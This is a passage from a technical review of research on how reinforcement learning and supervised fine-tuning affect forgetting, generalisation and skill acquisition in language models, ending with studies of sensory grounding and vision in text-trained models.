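To test the idea with little compute, the researchers trained a small network to look at a handwritten digit and name any digit of the same parity (odd or even). The network had also learned to classify pictures of clothing, the old skill used to measure forgetting. The divergence accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, while several measures of how much the parameters had changed accounted for only 34 to 58 percent. In language models, where the measurements were noisier, the divergence accounted for 71 percent.

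RL tends to stay close to the original model because it can only reinforce answers that the model already gives. Suppose that any even digit is a correct answer when the network is shown a 4, and that it gives "4" a probability of 50 percent, "2" 10 percent and the odd digits a combined 40 percent (invented numbers). Discarding the odd answers and scaling up the rest gives 83 percent for "4" and 17 percent for "2". Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this is the closest distribution to the original that is always correct, as measured by the KL divergence with the two models swapped, and that, under simplifying assumptions, RL converges on the closest solution it can represent. Copying a teacher who always answers "2" would be just as correct, but would move 90 percent of the network's probability.

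In this small task, the researchers could also calculate the closest correct labels. SFT on those labels forgot even less than RL did, and SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network matched RL. So a learner can keep its old skills without RL if it is given the right answers in nearly the form it would have reached by itself. For a language model, though, the obvious way to find such answers is to sample them from the model.

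### Which part of practice matters

Both teams tried to find out which feature of RL preserves old skills. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods on the chemistry questions. Two trained on the model's own attempts and two on fixed answers, and one method in each pair also made wrong answers less likely. Training on the model's own attempts caused less forgetting, while making wrong answers less likely had little effect.

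Chen and colleagues removed the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. This hardly affected forgetting, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. They also tried an older RL algorithm that does not compare attempts with a group average. Models trained with it usually learned less but still forgot little. Together, these tests are good evidence that on-policy data are the main reason RL causes little forgetting.

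Slightly outdated data can be enough to limit forgetting. Chen and colleagues sampled new answers from the learner at the start of each pass through the tasks, kept the correct ones and ran SFT on them. The model matched ordinary SFT on the new task with little or no forgetting. This takes less compute than RL, which samples at every step. When they sampled answers only once, before training began, the model forgot a great deal.

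That last result is hard to explain by distance, because Shenfeld and colleagues proved that the original model's correct answers are the closest possible correct target. One possible reason is that SFT had at most five sampled answers per task and learned to reproduce them word by word. Chen and colleagues also found only a moderate correlation of 0.52 between divergence and forgetting. In one case, a small Llama model moved less when trained on its own earlier answers than on the larger model's, yet it forgot more. Distance separates RL from SFT well, but it doesn't reliably rank different kinds of SFT by how much they forget. Chen and colleagues' simulations also suggest that RL starts to forget when the new task is far from anything the model already does.

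### Correct answers in someone else's style

Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, offer a different account of how correct answers can do harm. They studied a simple model that answers with one token and can express the same answer in several ways. Suppose that it is asked for 2 + 2 and gives "4", "four", "5" and "five" a probability of 25 percent each. Their formulas give the following pushes on each answer's score, before multiplying by the size of the update:

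| Answer | Push from RL | Push from copying a teacher who writes "4" |
|---|---|---|
| "4" | +0.125 | +0.75 |
| "four" | +0.125 | −0.25 |
| "5" | −0.125 | −0.25 |
| "five" | −0.125 | −0.25 |

RL treats the two correct answers, "4" and "four", alike. SFT lowers the probability of "four" as strongly as it lowers that of the wrong answers, because it learns only that the teacher did not write "four". The model also ties its new preference for "4" to features common in the new task's questions, so it may answer "4" to an old question with the same features when the right answer is "five".

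Liang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this makes SFT introduce errors on a task the model had mastered, even though every demonstration is correct. RL introduces none if it uses exact averages over questions and answers. In simulations of eight tasks in a row, RL made some errors when it had only 25 questions per task, but fewer than SFT. In simulations with exact averages, the gap between SFT and RL disappeared when the teachers had no favourite wording. In theory, the gap also closes if SFT on the new task continues long enough with small updates.

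The result is useful because it separates content from format. Every answer is correct in both kinds of training, and the harm comes from the teacher's choice of wording. But the proof assumes that the learner starts out equally likely to use each wording. If it had started with 40 percent on "4" and 10 percent on "four", RL would have pushed "4" up four times as hard as "four". A real language model starts with many such biases, so RL probably strengthens its existing style instead of staying neutral between wordings. This would still fit the finding that RL keeps a model close to where it started.

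### Giving SFT as many attempts as RL

The claim that SFT memorises is about how well a new skill carries over to other problems. Hou and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. RL raised the model's average score from 42.7 to 50.9 on five mathematics tests, and from 33.8 to 43.8 on twelve tests of other subjects, including science, planning and Chinese-language exams.

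They took answers for SFT from two models. One was Qwen3-14B, a stronger model that had no part in the RL run. The other was the learner itself after RL. In the smaller datasets, each problem had one correct answer. In the larger ones, the number of correct and wrong rollouts for each problem matched what RL had used, which came to 39,623 correct and 98,641 wrong. These are the averages on the twelve tests outside mathematics:

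| Source of the SFT answers | One answer per problem | About 138,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| The learner after RL | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| 90 percent learner after RL, 10 percent Qwen3-14B | 38.7 | 44.4 |

SFT's best score with one answer per problem was 40.1, achieved when 70 percent of the answers came from the RL-trained learner. SFT matched RL's score of 43.8 only with the larger dataset.

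The mixture's score of 44.4 is slightly higher than RL's, but each score has a standard error of about 0.4, which does not include variation between training runs. Hou and colleagues report no repeated runs. When they did the same experiment with Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture scored 42.6 and RL scored 42.5. It is fair to conclude that SFT matched RL, but not that it did better.

The gain came from having more distinct rollouts, not just from more training. When Hou and colleagues trained the model repeatedly on a smaller set of rollouts, with about the same total computation, it did worse outside mathematics. They had another language model label the methods in each solution, such as proof by contradiction or counting the same thing in two ways, and found 138 methods. Of these, 101 appeared at least 100 times each in a set with one rollout per problem from the RL-trained learner, and 132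 did with eight rollouts per problem. A model trained by SFT on rollouts without the rare methods used them less. On one test of professional and academic questions, it used a rare method in 40 correct answers, compared with 108 for the model trained on all the methods.

Training on wrong answers helps even though SFT makes them more likely. This may be because the reasoning in a solution can be sound until an error at the end. Two language models judged the intermediate steps to be entirely or mostly correct in 91 and 82 percent of a sample of the wrong rollouts. Replacing about 10,000 wrong rollouts with new correct ones didn't improve the average, which was 43.4 instead of 43.7.

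The twelve-test average is a flawed measure of "general reasoning". Four of the tests account for almost nine tenths of RL's gain. On one of them, MMLU-Pro, the score rose from 9.2 to 45.7. The questions have up to ten options, so guessing would score about 10 percent. The base model was probably failing to give answers in the format the test required. The model trained on one Qwen3-14B answer per problem scored only 1.1 on the same test, although it was about as good at mathematics as the RL-trained model. Some of RL's apparent advantage in reasoning, and some of what SFT later recovered, may therefore be the ability to answer in the expected format.

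### Varying the instructions

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, challenged the claim in the setting it came from. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on General Points and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them. The Sokoban moves were called up, down, left and right during training but had other names in the tests, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4. SFT failed completely on the renamed moves, as the earlier claim implies.

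Lin and colleagues suspected that the models had learned to ignore the part of the prompt that never changed. To check, they asked for numbered moves but accepted only the original words. The Qwen model succeeded in 93 percent of cases, which showed that it could still solve the puzzles but was ignoring the instruction to use numbers.

Naming the four moves with random words in each training example solved the problem. The Qwen model then solved 84 to 92 percent of puzzles whose moves had unfamiliar names, compared with 55 to 76 percent for RL. A search program had supplied all the correct moves, so none came from a language model's practice. In this case, better-designed instruction data completely replaced the learner's experience.

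The same remedy worked less well on harder problems. In General Points, the Qwen model trained by SFT with varied rules but no reasoning in the answers solved only 3 percent of problems with numbers from 14 to 19, which it had never seen in training. The model trained with RL solved 69 percent. Adding written-out reasoning to the SFT answers raised the SFT model's score to 84 percent. On Sokoban puzzles with a larger grid and a second box, adding reasoning raised SFT's success rate from 9 to 40 percent, compared with 10 percent for RL.

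Some of the RL results are weak baselines. The models could not earn rewards at first, so Lin and colleagues gave them ten steps of SFT on written-out reasoning before RL. Even then, the Llama model trained with RL solved only 43 percent of the ordinary Sokoban puzzles, compared with 99 percent for SFT with reasoning. The RL model had barely learned the game, so its failure on harder versions is weak evidence of how well practice carries over. When the same Llama model played General Points with five cards, RL outperformed SFT, 37 percent to 23.

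### Where the answers came from

The source of the SFT answers affects what can be concluded from these results. Lin and colleagues produced the written reasoning for SFT by training a third model, Qwen3-8B, with RL on each game, then sampling 16 attempts per problem from it and keeping the correct ones. In Hou and colleagues' experiments, SFT also needed answers from the RL-trained learner to match RL.

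| Test | Source of the SFT answers | Had the source practised this task with RL? | SFT score | RL score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve tests after training on mathematics | The learner after RL | Yes | 43.7 | 43.8 |
| The same twelve tests | Qwen3-14B | Not in this experiment | 36.7 | 43.8 |
| Sokoban with renamed moves | Search program | No | 84 to 92 | 55 to 76 |
| General Points with larger numbers | Qwen3-8B after RL | Yes | 84 | 69 |
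| General Points with larger numbers | Bare answers found by search | No | 3 | 69 |

In most of the successful cases, then, SFT reused experience that another training run had already turned into text. The same was true in the forgetting studies, where SFT on an RL-trained model's outputs matched RL in Shenfeld and colleagues' small task and came close in Chen and colleagues' experiments with language models.

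A developer can pay for one RL run and then train many models on its results, without the instability of RL or the cost of scoring new attempts. A model's training data evidently doesn't have to come from its own actions, as long as the recorded answers suit it. But some model has to go through RL first. With the same number of rollouts, training on Qwen3-14B's answers alone would have produced about 30 percent of RL's gain on Hou and colleagues' twelve tests. Whether RL created new abilities or brought out ones from pretraining is a separate question.

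The comparison doesn't establish that the missing 70 percent was experience, because Qwen3-14B's answers also differ in style from the learner's. Style alone can interfere with what a model already knows, as Liang and colleagues showed in their simple model. The models that produced the solutions differ both in how familiar they are to the learner and in how much they have practiced these problems. Rewording the RL-trained learner's solutions in Qwen3-14B's style and training on those would help separate the two factors. Any advantage that remained would have to come from the content of the solutions.

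Qwen3-14B's answers also draw on some experience. Hou and colleagues sampled up to 128 attempts per problem to find a correct one for the smaller dataset, which requires a way to score attempts. Lin and colleagues note that Qwen3-8B, from the same series, learned partly from stronger models, and those models had probably practised with RL. The search programs for Sokoban and General Points are the only sources in the table that clearly didn't depend on any model's practice. They could find correct answers because the rules of both games are known and a computer can search through the possibilities, but no such program exists for running a company or repairing an unfamiliar machine.

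### A teacher for the learner's own attempts

On-policy distillation, which Thinking Machines used in the comparison described earlier, falls between copying answers and learning from results. The learner makes an attempt, as in RL, but a teacher model grades each token instead of a scorer grading the result. In a common version, training reduces this quantity:

> average over the learner's attempts y of: sum over tokens yₜ of [ log P_learner(yₜ) − log P_teacher(yₜ) ]

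Each probability depends on the task and on the tokens written so far. Suppose the learner writes "7 × 8 = 54", and it assigned "54" a probability of 0.6 while the teacher assigns it 0.01. That token adds log(0.6/0.01) ≈ 4.1 to the total. A sensible token with a probability of 0.5 under the learner and 0.6 under the teacher adds about −0.2. The larger value shows where the learner went wrong, whereas GRPO would have given every token in the attempt the same weight.

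This method is close to DAgger, in which an expert corrected the learner in situations the learner had reached. It also fits what the forgetting studies found about on-policy data. Hou and colleagues describe it as a way to reduce the forgetting caused by ordinary SFT while using fewer samples and less computation than RL.

In on-policy distillation, the learner's actions determine what it sees, but it gets no feedback from an environment, such as the result of running a program or an opponent's reply. If the teacher mistakes broken code for working code, the learner will learn to make the same mistake. The objective also doesn't reward the learner for surpassing the teacher, since the loss is lowest when the two behave identically. On-policy distillation can therefore replace RL for a learner that has a better model to learn from, but not for the best model available, which has no such teacher.

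A newer variant uses one model in both roles. Liang and colleagues describe a 2026 method in which the model uses a worked demonstration to grade attempts it made without seeing it. The method reduced forgetting and needed no score, but it still requires a demonstration from someone who can already do the task.

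## Experiments on whether practice can replace earlier reading

Every model in those comparisons was pretrained on a lot of text, including plenty of mathematics, before RL. The results therefore don't show what RL can achieve when the relevant text was missing from pretraining, or whether a developer who left it out can make up for it later. Researchers have studied these questions by counting the problems that models can solve before and after RL, and by training small models on text whose contents they know exactly.

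### Counting the problems within reach

A model's score on single attempts can rise because it has learned something new, or because it now does reliably what it used to do occasionally. To tell these apart, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p:

> pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Take two problems, with invented numbers:

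| | Problem A, per attempt | Problem B, per attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 30% | 2% | 16% | 96% |
| After RL | 95% | 0% | 47.5% | 50% |

Before RL, pass@128 on problem B is 1 − 0.98¹²⁸ ≈ 0.92. RL triples the score on single attempts, but afterwards the model cannot solve problem B in any number of attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The RL-trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its RL-trained version when both had 128 attempts at each.

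With that many attempts, a model may get the right number by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on 25 school-level problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They saw the same pattern in programming, where a wrong program has almost no chance of passing every test. They concluded that current RL methods mostly make a model quicker to find solutions it could already produce.

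By contrast, training on written solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, raised the smaller model's whole curve above the base model's. DeepSeek-R1 had practised with RL, so this is another case of one model gaining from text that recorded another's practice.

### What RL adds and what it loses

A fall in pass@k is a net result, since RL could make ten problems solvable and twenty others unsolvable. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) separates the gains from the losses by tracking only the problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some of these became solvable during RL, including some on a benchmark outside the training data, but the model stopped solving a growing number of other problems as training went on. The base model may already have been able to solve some of the problems it failed, because a model that solves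 a problem once in a thousand attempts on average still has a 77 percent chance of failing 256 times in a row.

Researchers can study this more closely in chess, because each position has a limited number of legal moves and they can calculate the probability a model gives each one. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then ran RL on puzzles. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On harder ones, it more often lifted a correct move from below 5 percent probability into the model's top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already preferred. This mixture would explain why success on single attempts improves so much more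 than pass@k.

Whether a move that rises from 2 percent to first choice counts as a new skill depends partly on the definition. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) favours the narrower view that it does not, because RL changed which answers models gave but not how they represented arithmetic errors internally. Longer practice may go further. In 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained a model with a prolonged form of RL called ProRL. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) reports that ProRL brought large gains on synthetic reasoning tasks where base models do badly.

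### Combining skills the model already has

A model can have two skills and still fail a task that needs both. Lifan Yuan and colleagues tested this with made-up functions. After RL, their models could compute f(g(x)) for new combinations that the base model couldn't handle. *OMEGA* (2025) reports nearly the opposite for mathematics. After RL on separate skills, models often scored above 69 percent on each, but they rarely solved problems that needed two together, and they stayed near zero on most problems that required a new strategy.

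The practice tasks probably explain much of the difference. The *OMEGA* models had practised each skill alone, while Yuan and colleagues' models had practised combinations. *Composition-RL* (2026) chained pairs of ordinary problems so that the answer to one became an input to the next. After RL on these pairs, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 69 percent of three-problem chains, compared with 40 percent after RL on the original problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78 and 58 percent. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used Countdown, a game in which the player combines a few given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The gains from RL carried over to games with more numbers and to expressions with unfamiliar structures, though some lopsided structures remained difficult.

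Practising combinations isn't always enough either. In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL on chains of three to five sub-problems helped a model that had already read worked chains of two, but not a model that had learned only the separate parts. This conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' result, possibly because a model that never completes a chain has no success for RL to reinforce. In that case, a few written examples of combining skills can help more than any amount of practice.

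### How much reading practice needs

Researchers can't use public models to measure how much of this depends on earlier reading, because outsiders don't know exactly what the models were trained on. Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem by generating all the text themselves. A program created a network of related quantities, such as lions, elephants and total animals, and turned it into a word problem about a zoo, a school or a film festival. More arithmetic operations made a problem harder. The models had 100 million parameters and were pretrained on 10 billion tokens. An attempt counted as correct only if every step was right.

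Zhang and colleagues pretrained a model on problems with 2 to 10 operations, then ran RL on about 200,000 problems of various lengths. On problems within the pretraining range, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, much as Yue and colleagues had found. When the model practised on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which it could solve occasionally before RL, pass@128 rose on those and on problems with 15 to 20, by up to 42 percentage points. The model improved little when it practised on problems with 17 to 20 operations, because it almost never solved one. Zhang and colleagues think this reconciles the two sides, since pretraining had covered the standard benchmarks well but the synthetic tasks hardly at all.

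They then varied how much of the pretraining text was about schools. The rest was zoo problems with 2 to 20 operations.

| School problems in pretraining | School problems in RL | Result on school problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | Half | RL fails |
| 0.1%, two operations only | Half | RL fails |
| 1%, two operations only | Half | RL succeeds, even at 20 operations |
| 1%, two operations only | 0 to 1% | Little improvement |
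| 1%, two operations only | 10% | pass@128 rises by more than 76 points |
| 0.1%, 2 to 20 operations | None | Substantial success |

When two-operation school problems made up one percent of the pretraining text, or about 100 million tokens, RL could teach the model to write solutions ten times as long. This was presumably because the model had learned long calculations from the zoo problems and only needed to connect them to schools. RL couldn't do this with a tenth as much school text. But one percent is not a general threshold. In the last row, 0.1 percent was enough without any practice on school problems, because the ones in the pretraining text included long ones. Reading also has limits, since in the fourth row the same one percent of two-operation problems did little good without practice on school problems.

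Earlier reading can also reduce the gain from practice. Zhang and colleagues varied the share of pretraining problems near the top of the difficulty range, then gave every model the same RL. When these harder problems made up 20 percent of the total, RL raised pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations by more than 22 points. At 50 percent, the model performed better both before and after RL, but RL added less.

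For a given amount of computation, a developer can also choose between RL and more reading in midtraining. By Zhang and colleagues' estimate, practising on one problem, with six attempts, costs as much as reading about 20,000 tokens:

> 5/3 × 6 attempts × 2,048 tokens = 20,480 tokens

The model did best on single attempts at problems with 11 to 14 operations when 80 percent of the budget went to midtraining and the rest to RL. The hardest problems needed more RL, although a mixture beat RL alone by 10.8 percent in the main comparison. At budgets of 8.4 billion tokens and above, RL alone reached the highest pass@128 on the hardest problems. RL could therefore replace some midtraining for a model with a sound foundation, if the budget allowed enough RL.

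### Reasoning data added early or late

In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) tested whether later training could make up for data missing from earlier training in much larger models. They trained 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on a trillion tokens each. They trained one only on general text, mathematics and code. For the others, a fifth of the training text consisted of questions with written reasoning and answers. They then trained all the models with SFT on reasoning examples, and two of them further with RL. The tests differ between columns, so scores are comparable only within a column.

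| Reasoning data in pretraining | After pretraining | After SFT | After SFT and RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 26.6 | 37.9 |
| None, with twice as much SFT | | 34.0 | |
| Small, high-quality set | 55.0 | 37.3 | |
| Large, varied set | 64.1 | 46.7 | |
| Both sets | 64.1 | 51.0 | 56.7 |

Doubling the SFT data helped the model that had started without reasoning data, but that model still scored 3 points below the weakest of the others and 17 below the best. After RL, the gap between the best and worst models was almost 19 points. On a 2024 mathematics competition, the model with both early sets scored 45 percent and the one with neither scored 12 percent.

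The benefit of early data sometimes appeared only after later training. Adding the small set to the large one in pretraining made no difference to the base model's scores, but it raised scores by 4 points after SFT. A developer who tested only the base models would have seen no reason to keep the small set.

The experiment shows that an ordinary amount of fine-tuning, followed by RL, fell well short of replacing the reasoning data missing from pretraining. It doesn't prove that early data is irreplaceable. The early reasoning data came to about 200 billion tokens and the SFT data to 4.8 million examples, so a fair comparison would have added much more data at the later stage. SFT may also have damaged the model that started without reasoning data. Its average on two tests of academic knowledge fell from 47 percent after pretraining to 39 percent at the end, while the model with both sets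 rose from 54 to 65, although the testing method also changed.

### Habits that make practice work

Late reading can be enough when the model lacks only a little. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) applied the same RL to two models with 3 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The task was again Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, for example, one answer is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60 percent and Llama only 30.

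Even before RL, Qwen often checked its results and abandoned approaches that weren't working. It also set intermediate goals and worked backwards from the target more often than Llama did. Llama rarely showed these useful behaviors, so RL had little to strengthen.

To test this explanation, Gandhi and colleagues first trained Llama on example solutions that another model had written to display the habits. After the same RL, Llama matched or beat Qwen. It did equally well when all the example solutions reached wrong answers. Training it first on padding of the same length without reasoning left it at 30 to 35 percent after RL, so the extra length did not cause the improvement.

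These examples were about Countdown itself, so Gandhi and colleagues also tried more general text. A larger Qwen model picked out mathematical web pages that contained the habits and rewrote them as questions, thoughts and answers. For comparison, it rewrote pages without the habits in the same format. Each set came to 8.3 million tokens. Llama improved about as much as Qwen under RL after training on the pages with the habits, but only a little after training on the others. The two sets had the same format and size and were written by the same model, so the difference came from the content. Very little text was enough, probably because Llama needed to learn a way of working rather than many facts.

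### Random scores that improve a model

RL can improve a model even when the scores carry no information about whether its answers are correct. Rulin Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, ran RL on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with scores assigned at random. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when the scores were correct. With random scores, Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little or got worse.

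Shao and colleagues trace this to the rule in GRPO that limits how much an update can change a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20 percent in either direction. A token at 90 percent can rise to 100, because its upper limit would be 108, but it cannot fall below 72. A token at 1 percent can move only between 0.8 and 1.2. Random scores push probabilities up as often as down, but the rule blocks more falls than rises for likely tokens, so strong habits get stronger. One of Qwen's strong habits was writing computer code as part of its reasoning. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that about 65 percent of answers contained code before training and over 90 percent did afterwards, and that answers with code were more often right.

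Other researchers suspect that Qwen had seen the test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that when given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6 percent of the problems, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama3.1-8B. On a benchmark that Qwen could not have seen, only training with correct scores gave steady gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) adds that a mismatch in prompt format probably made the base model's starting test score too low. *Checking the Checkers* also describes a third explanation, that strong models of any family can improve this way, and leaves the question open.

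Under any of these explanations, the random scores could not have taught the model any mathematics. The model must have gained the 21 points by making better use of what it had already learned, or by answering in a more suitable format. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes training on random scores to find out what a model can already do. A rise in a benchmark score after RL is therefore weak evidence that practice has replaced reading, unless researchers also run a comparison with random scores or use a test newer than the model.

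### A theory of why practice needs a start

Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni (2026), in *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects*, a paper for the ICML 2026 conference, derive a similar dependence on earlier data in a simple mathematical setting. A model sees inputs and outputs that follow a hidden linear rule, such as y = 3a + 2b, and has to estimate the coefficients. After pretraining it does this in several steps, each of which corrects the previous estimate. The inputs in pretraining vary a lot in some directions and little in others, and the test adds variation in certain directions. In each direction, a step multiplies the remaining error by roughly:

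> ρ = variation added by the test / variation covered in pretraining

If the test adds 0.5 where pretraining covered 1, ρ is 0.5, and three steps shrink the error to an eighth of its original size. With 1 added and only 0.1 covered, ρ is 10, and the error is a thousand times larger after three steps.

Their version of RL scores only the final estimate. When ρ is below 1, training can safely refine what the model does. When ρ is large, a small change in the parameters has an enormous effect on the final error, so training must take tiny steps and may become unstable. RL therefore works best with a lot of data on tasks that pretraining partly covered. SFT provides the correct estimate at every step, so mistakes don't build up. It gains most from a few examples that are hard for the pretrained model, and too many can disrupt what the model has already learned.

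The theory fits the failure of RL on Zhang and colleagues' longest problems, and Akter and colleagues' finding that doubling a set of mixed-quality SFT examples lowered mathematics scores by about 5 points. However, Javanmard and colleagues' largest test used a model with 9.5 million parameters, and their theory leaves out the sampling of attempts, so it doesn't cover whether a model happens to find a good answer. GRPO gets no signal from tasks that are too hard, which is a different obstacle with the same practical effect.

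### Complements first, partial substitutes later

Shen and colleagues' chess experiments measure how reading changes the value of practice. Over the range they tested, this formula fitted a model's score on puzzles of intermediate difficulty:

> score after RL = f(L) + g × log₁₀(C / C₀)

L is the prediction error after pretraining, C is the computation spent on RL, and C₀ is a fixed reference amount. The function f rises as L falls, so a model that predicts human games better also ends up solving more puzzles. The gain from ten times as much practice is g, which was larger for models that had read more games. Its correlation with the number of pretraining tokens was 0.84. Reading and practice are therefore complements, since g would be the same for every model if they contributed separately.

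A developer with a fixed budget can still exchange some reading for practice, or the reverse. For the smallest model, with 20 million parameters, the best share of computation for RL rose from 5 to 32 percent as the total budget grew. At small budgets, RL that started too early never caught up with RL on a model that had read more text first. At larger budgets, further reading helped less and practice could partly replace it, as in Zhang and colleagues' midtraining comparison.

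Reading and practice are complements while a model lacks the basic material, and partial substitutes once it has enough to succeed occasionally. The experiments with fully known pretraining text used models with 100 million parameters for generated word problems and up to 1 billion for chess. Shen and colleagues found the same relationship in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on 10 to 200 billion tokens, mostly of mathematics, and Akter and colleagues' results at 8 billion parameters agree. Yue and colleagues used larger models but did not control their pretraining text. None of these experiments shows how little reading would be enough for a model as large as those leading companies now train.

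## Sensory and robot experiments on what text and video can replace

The experiments described so far compared one kind of text with another, or with practice at writing it. Text is a less obvious replacement for seeing, touching or moving. LeCun's argument and the grounding objection both imply that it will fail somewhere, and researchers have tried to find out where by testing what language models know about the senses. Robot builders face a similar question about whether video of people can replace recordings of robots. Filming a person folding shirts is cheap, while recording a robot at the same job takes a robot and someone to steer it.

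### What models know about sensation

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares how people and models rate about 4,442 English words. In earlier surveys, 829 people had rated the words on general scales, such as how pleasant or exciting they are, and 3,500 others had rated how much people experience each thing through six senses and through actions with five parts of the body. The researchers gave four models from 2023 nearly the same instructions. They had to ask what "human beings" experience, because the models kept answering that they had no body.

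A rank correlation measures the match. It is 1 if a model puts the words in the same order as people do, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. These are some of the results for OpenAI's models, partly from an earlier version of the paper, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023):

| Scale | GPT-3.5, trained on text | GPT-4, trained on text and images |
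|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Ease of imagining | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Experience through sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Experience through the foot or leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Median of the 7 general scales | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Median of the 11 sensory and motor scales | 0.35 | 0.57 |

Because people disagree with one another, Xu and colleagues checked whether each model agreed with individual people about as well as those people agreed among themselves. The models did so in 16 of 28 comparisons on the general scales, 4 of 24 on the sensory scales and 2 of 20 on the motor scales. All six sensory and motor successes came from GPT-4.

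GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on scales related to sight. How closely a scale was related to sight explained 70 percent of the variation in improvement, and 26 percent in a similar comparison of two Google models. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that training on images helped. But the companies disclose little about how these models differ, and results from other models make the role of images less clear. DeepSeek-V3, a later model trained only on text, did about as well as GPT-4. GPT-4o-mini can process images, yet its ratings on the sight scale had a correlation of −0.08 with people's ratings, according to *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* (Wu, Conde and colleagues, 2026).

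Wu and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on human ratings of about 2,400 words and tested it on others. They measured how closely the model matched people on which words are similar in sensory and motor terms. The correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised it to 0.58 for English words. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but they also improved the match on bodily actions, from 0.11 to 0.35. The model can't have memorised the answers, so it had probably learned much about sensation already and needed to learn how to express it as a rating. Training on questions and answers about the senses helped much less, which also suggests that format was part of the problem.

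The gap persists in newer models. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) describes two experiments in which 21 models listed properties of abstract concepts, and their lists differed greatly from people's in how much they drew on the senses, feelings and social life. Qiu (2025), however, reports that predicting language is enough to produce concepts that match human judgements and patterns of brain activity. Both can be right, since a model could organise concepts much as people do and still mention different things when asked about them. Ratings and lists are also a weak test of what bodily experience contributes, because someone may know that kicking involves the leg and still be unable to kick a ball straight.

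### Colour without sight

People born blind also learn about colour mainly from language. Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues found in 2021 that blind adults were less likely than sighted adults to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs are red. But the two groups reasoned alike about why things have the colours they do. Both expected two bananas or two stop signs to match in colour more often than two cars, because a car's colour has no function, and both reasoned the same way about invented objects.

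In a 2019 study of what people know about animals' appearance, Kim, Bedny and a colleague found that blind and sighted people largely agreed about shape, size and skin texture but not about colour, even though sighted people found colour the easiest to put into words. The blind participants seemed to infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was and where it lived, instead of remembering descriptions. They had learned a working theory of colour from language but lacked some of the particular facts. A model that has read about yellow bananas thousands of times may have fewer such gaps. The blind participants had also never seen colour, and these tests could not measure how much difference that makes.

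### Images when text is scarce

If images and text convey partly the same information, images should help most when a learner has little text. Chengxu Zhuang, Evelina Fedorenko and Jacob Andreas tested this in *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes* (2023). They trained language models with and without images on datasets of different sizes, then measured what the models learned about word meanings. Images made learning more efficient, but almost only on small datasets, and text that showed words in rich contexts sometimes cancelled the benefit. The two sources still taught different things, since models that relied mainly on images learned different word representations from models that relied on text.

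In 2024 the same researchers got more out of the images with a new method that links individual words to pictures. It lowered a standard measure of prediction error by about 5 percent on small datasets. But in that year's BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on roughly the amount of language a child encounters, no entry that used images beat the organisers' own models. For learning what words mean, images seem to partly substitute for text, but they help less as text becomes plentiful. The largest language models are trained on far more text than the amounts at which these experiments found a benefit.

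### Visual skills that come from text

Text can also prepare a model to use images. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, a study from Meta, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained language models on text alone, then connected each to a network already trained to process images. A short round of training on about a million captioned images and 3.5 million instruction examples taught the combined system to answer questions about pictures. Only the text in the first stage varied, so differences in the final scores came from that text.

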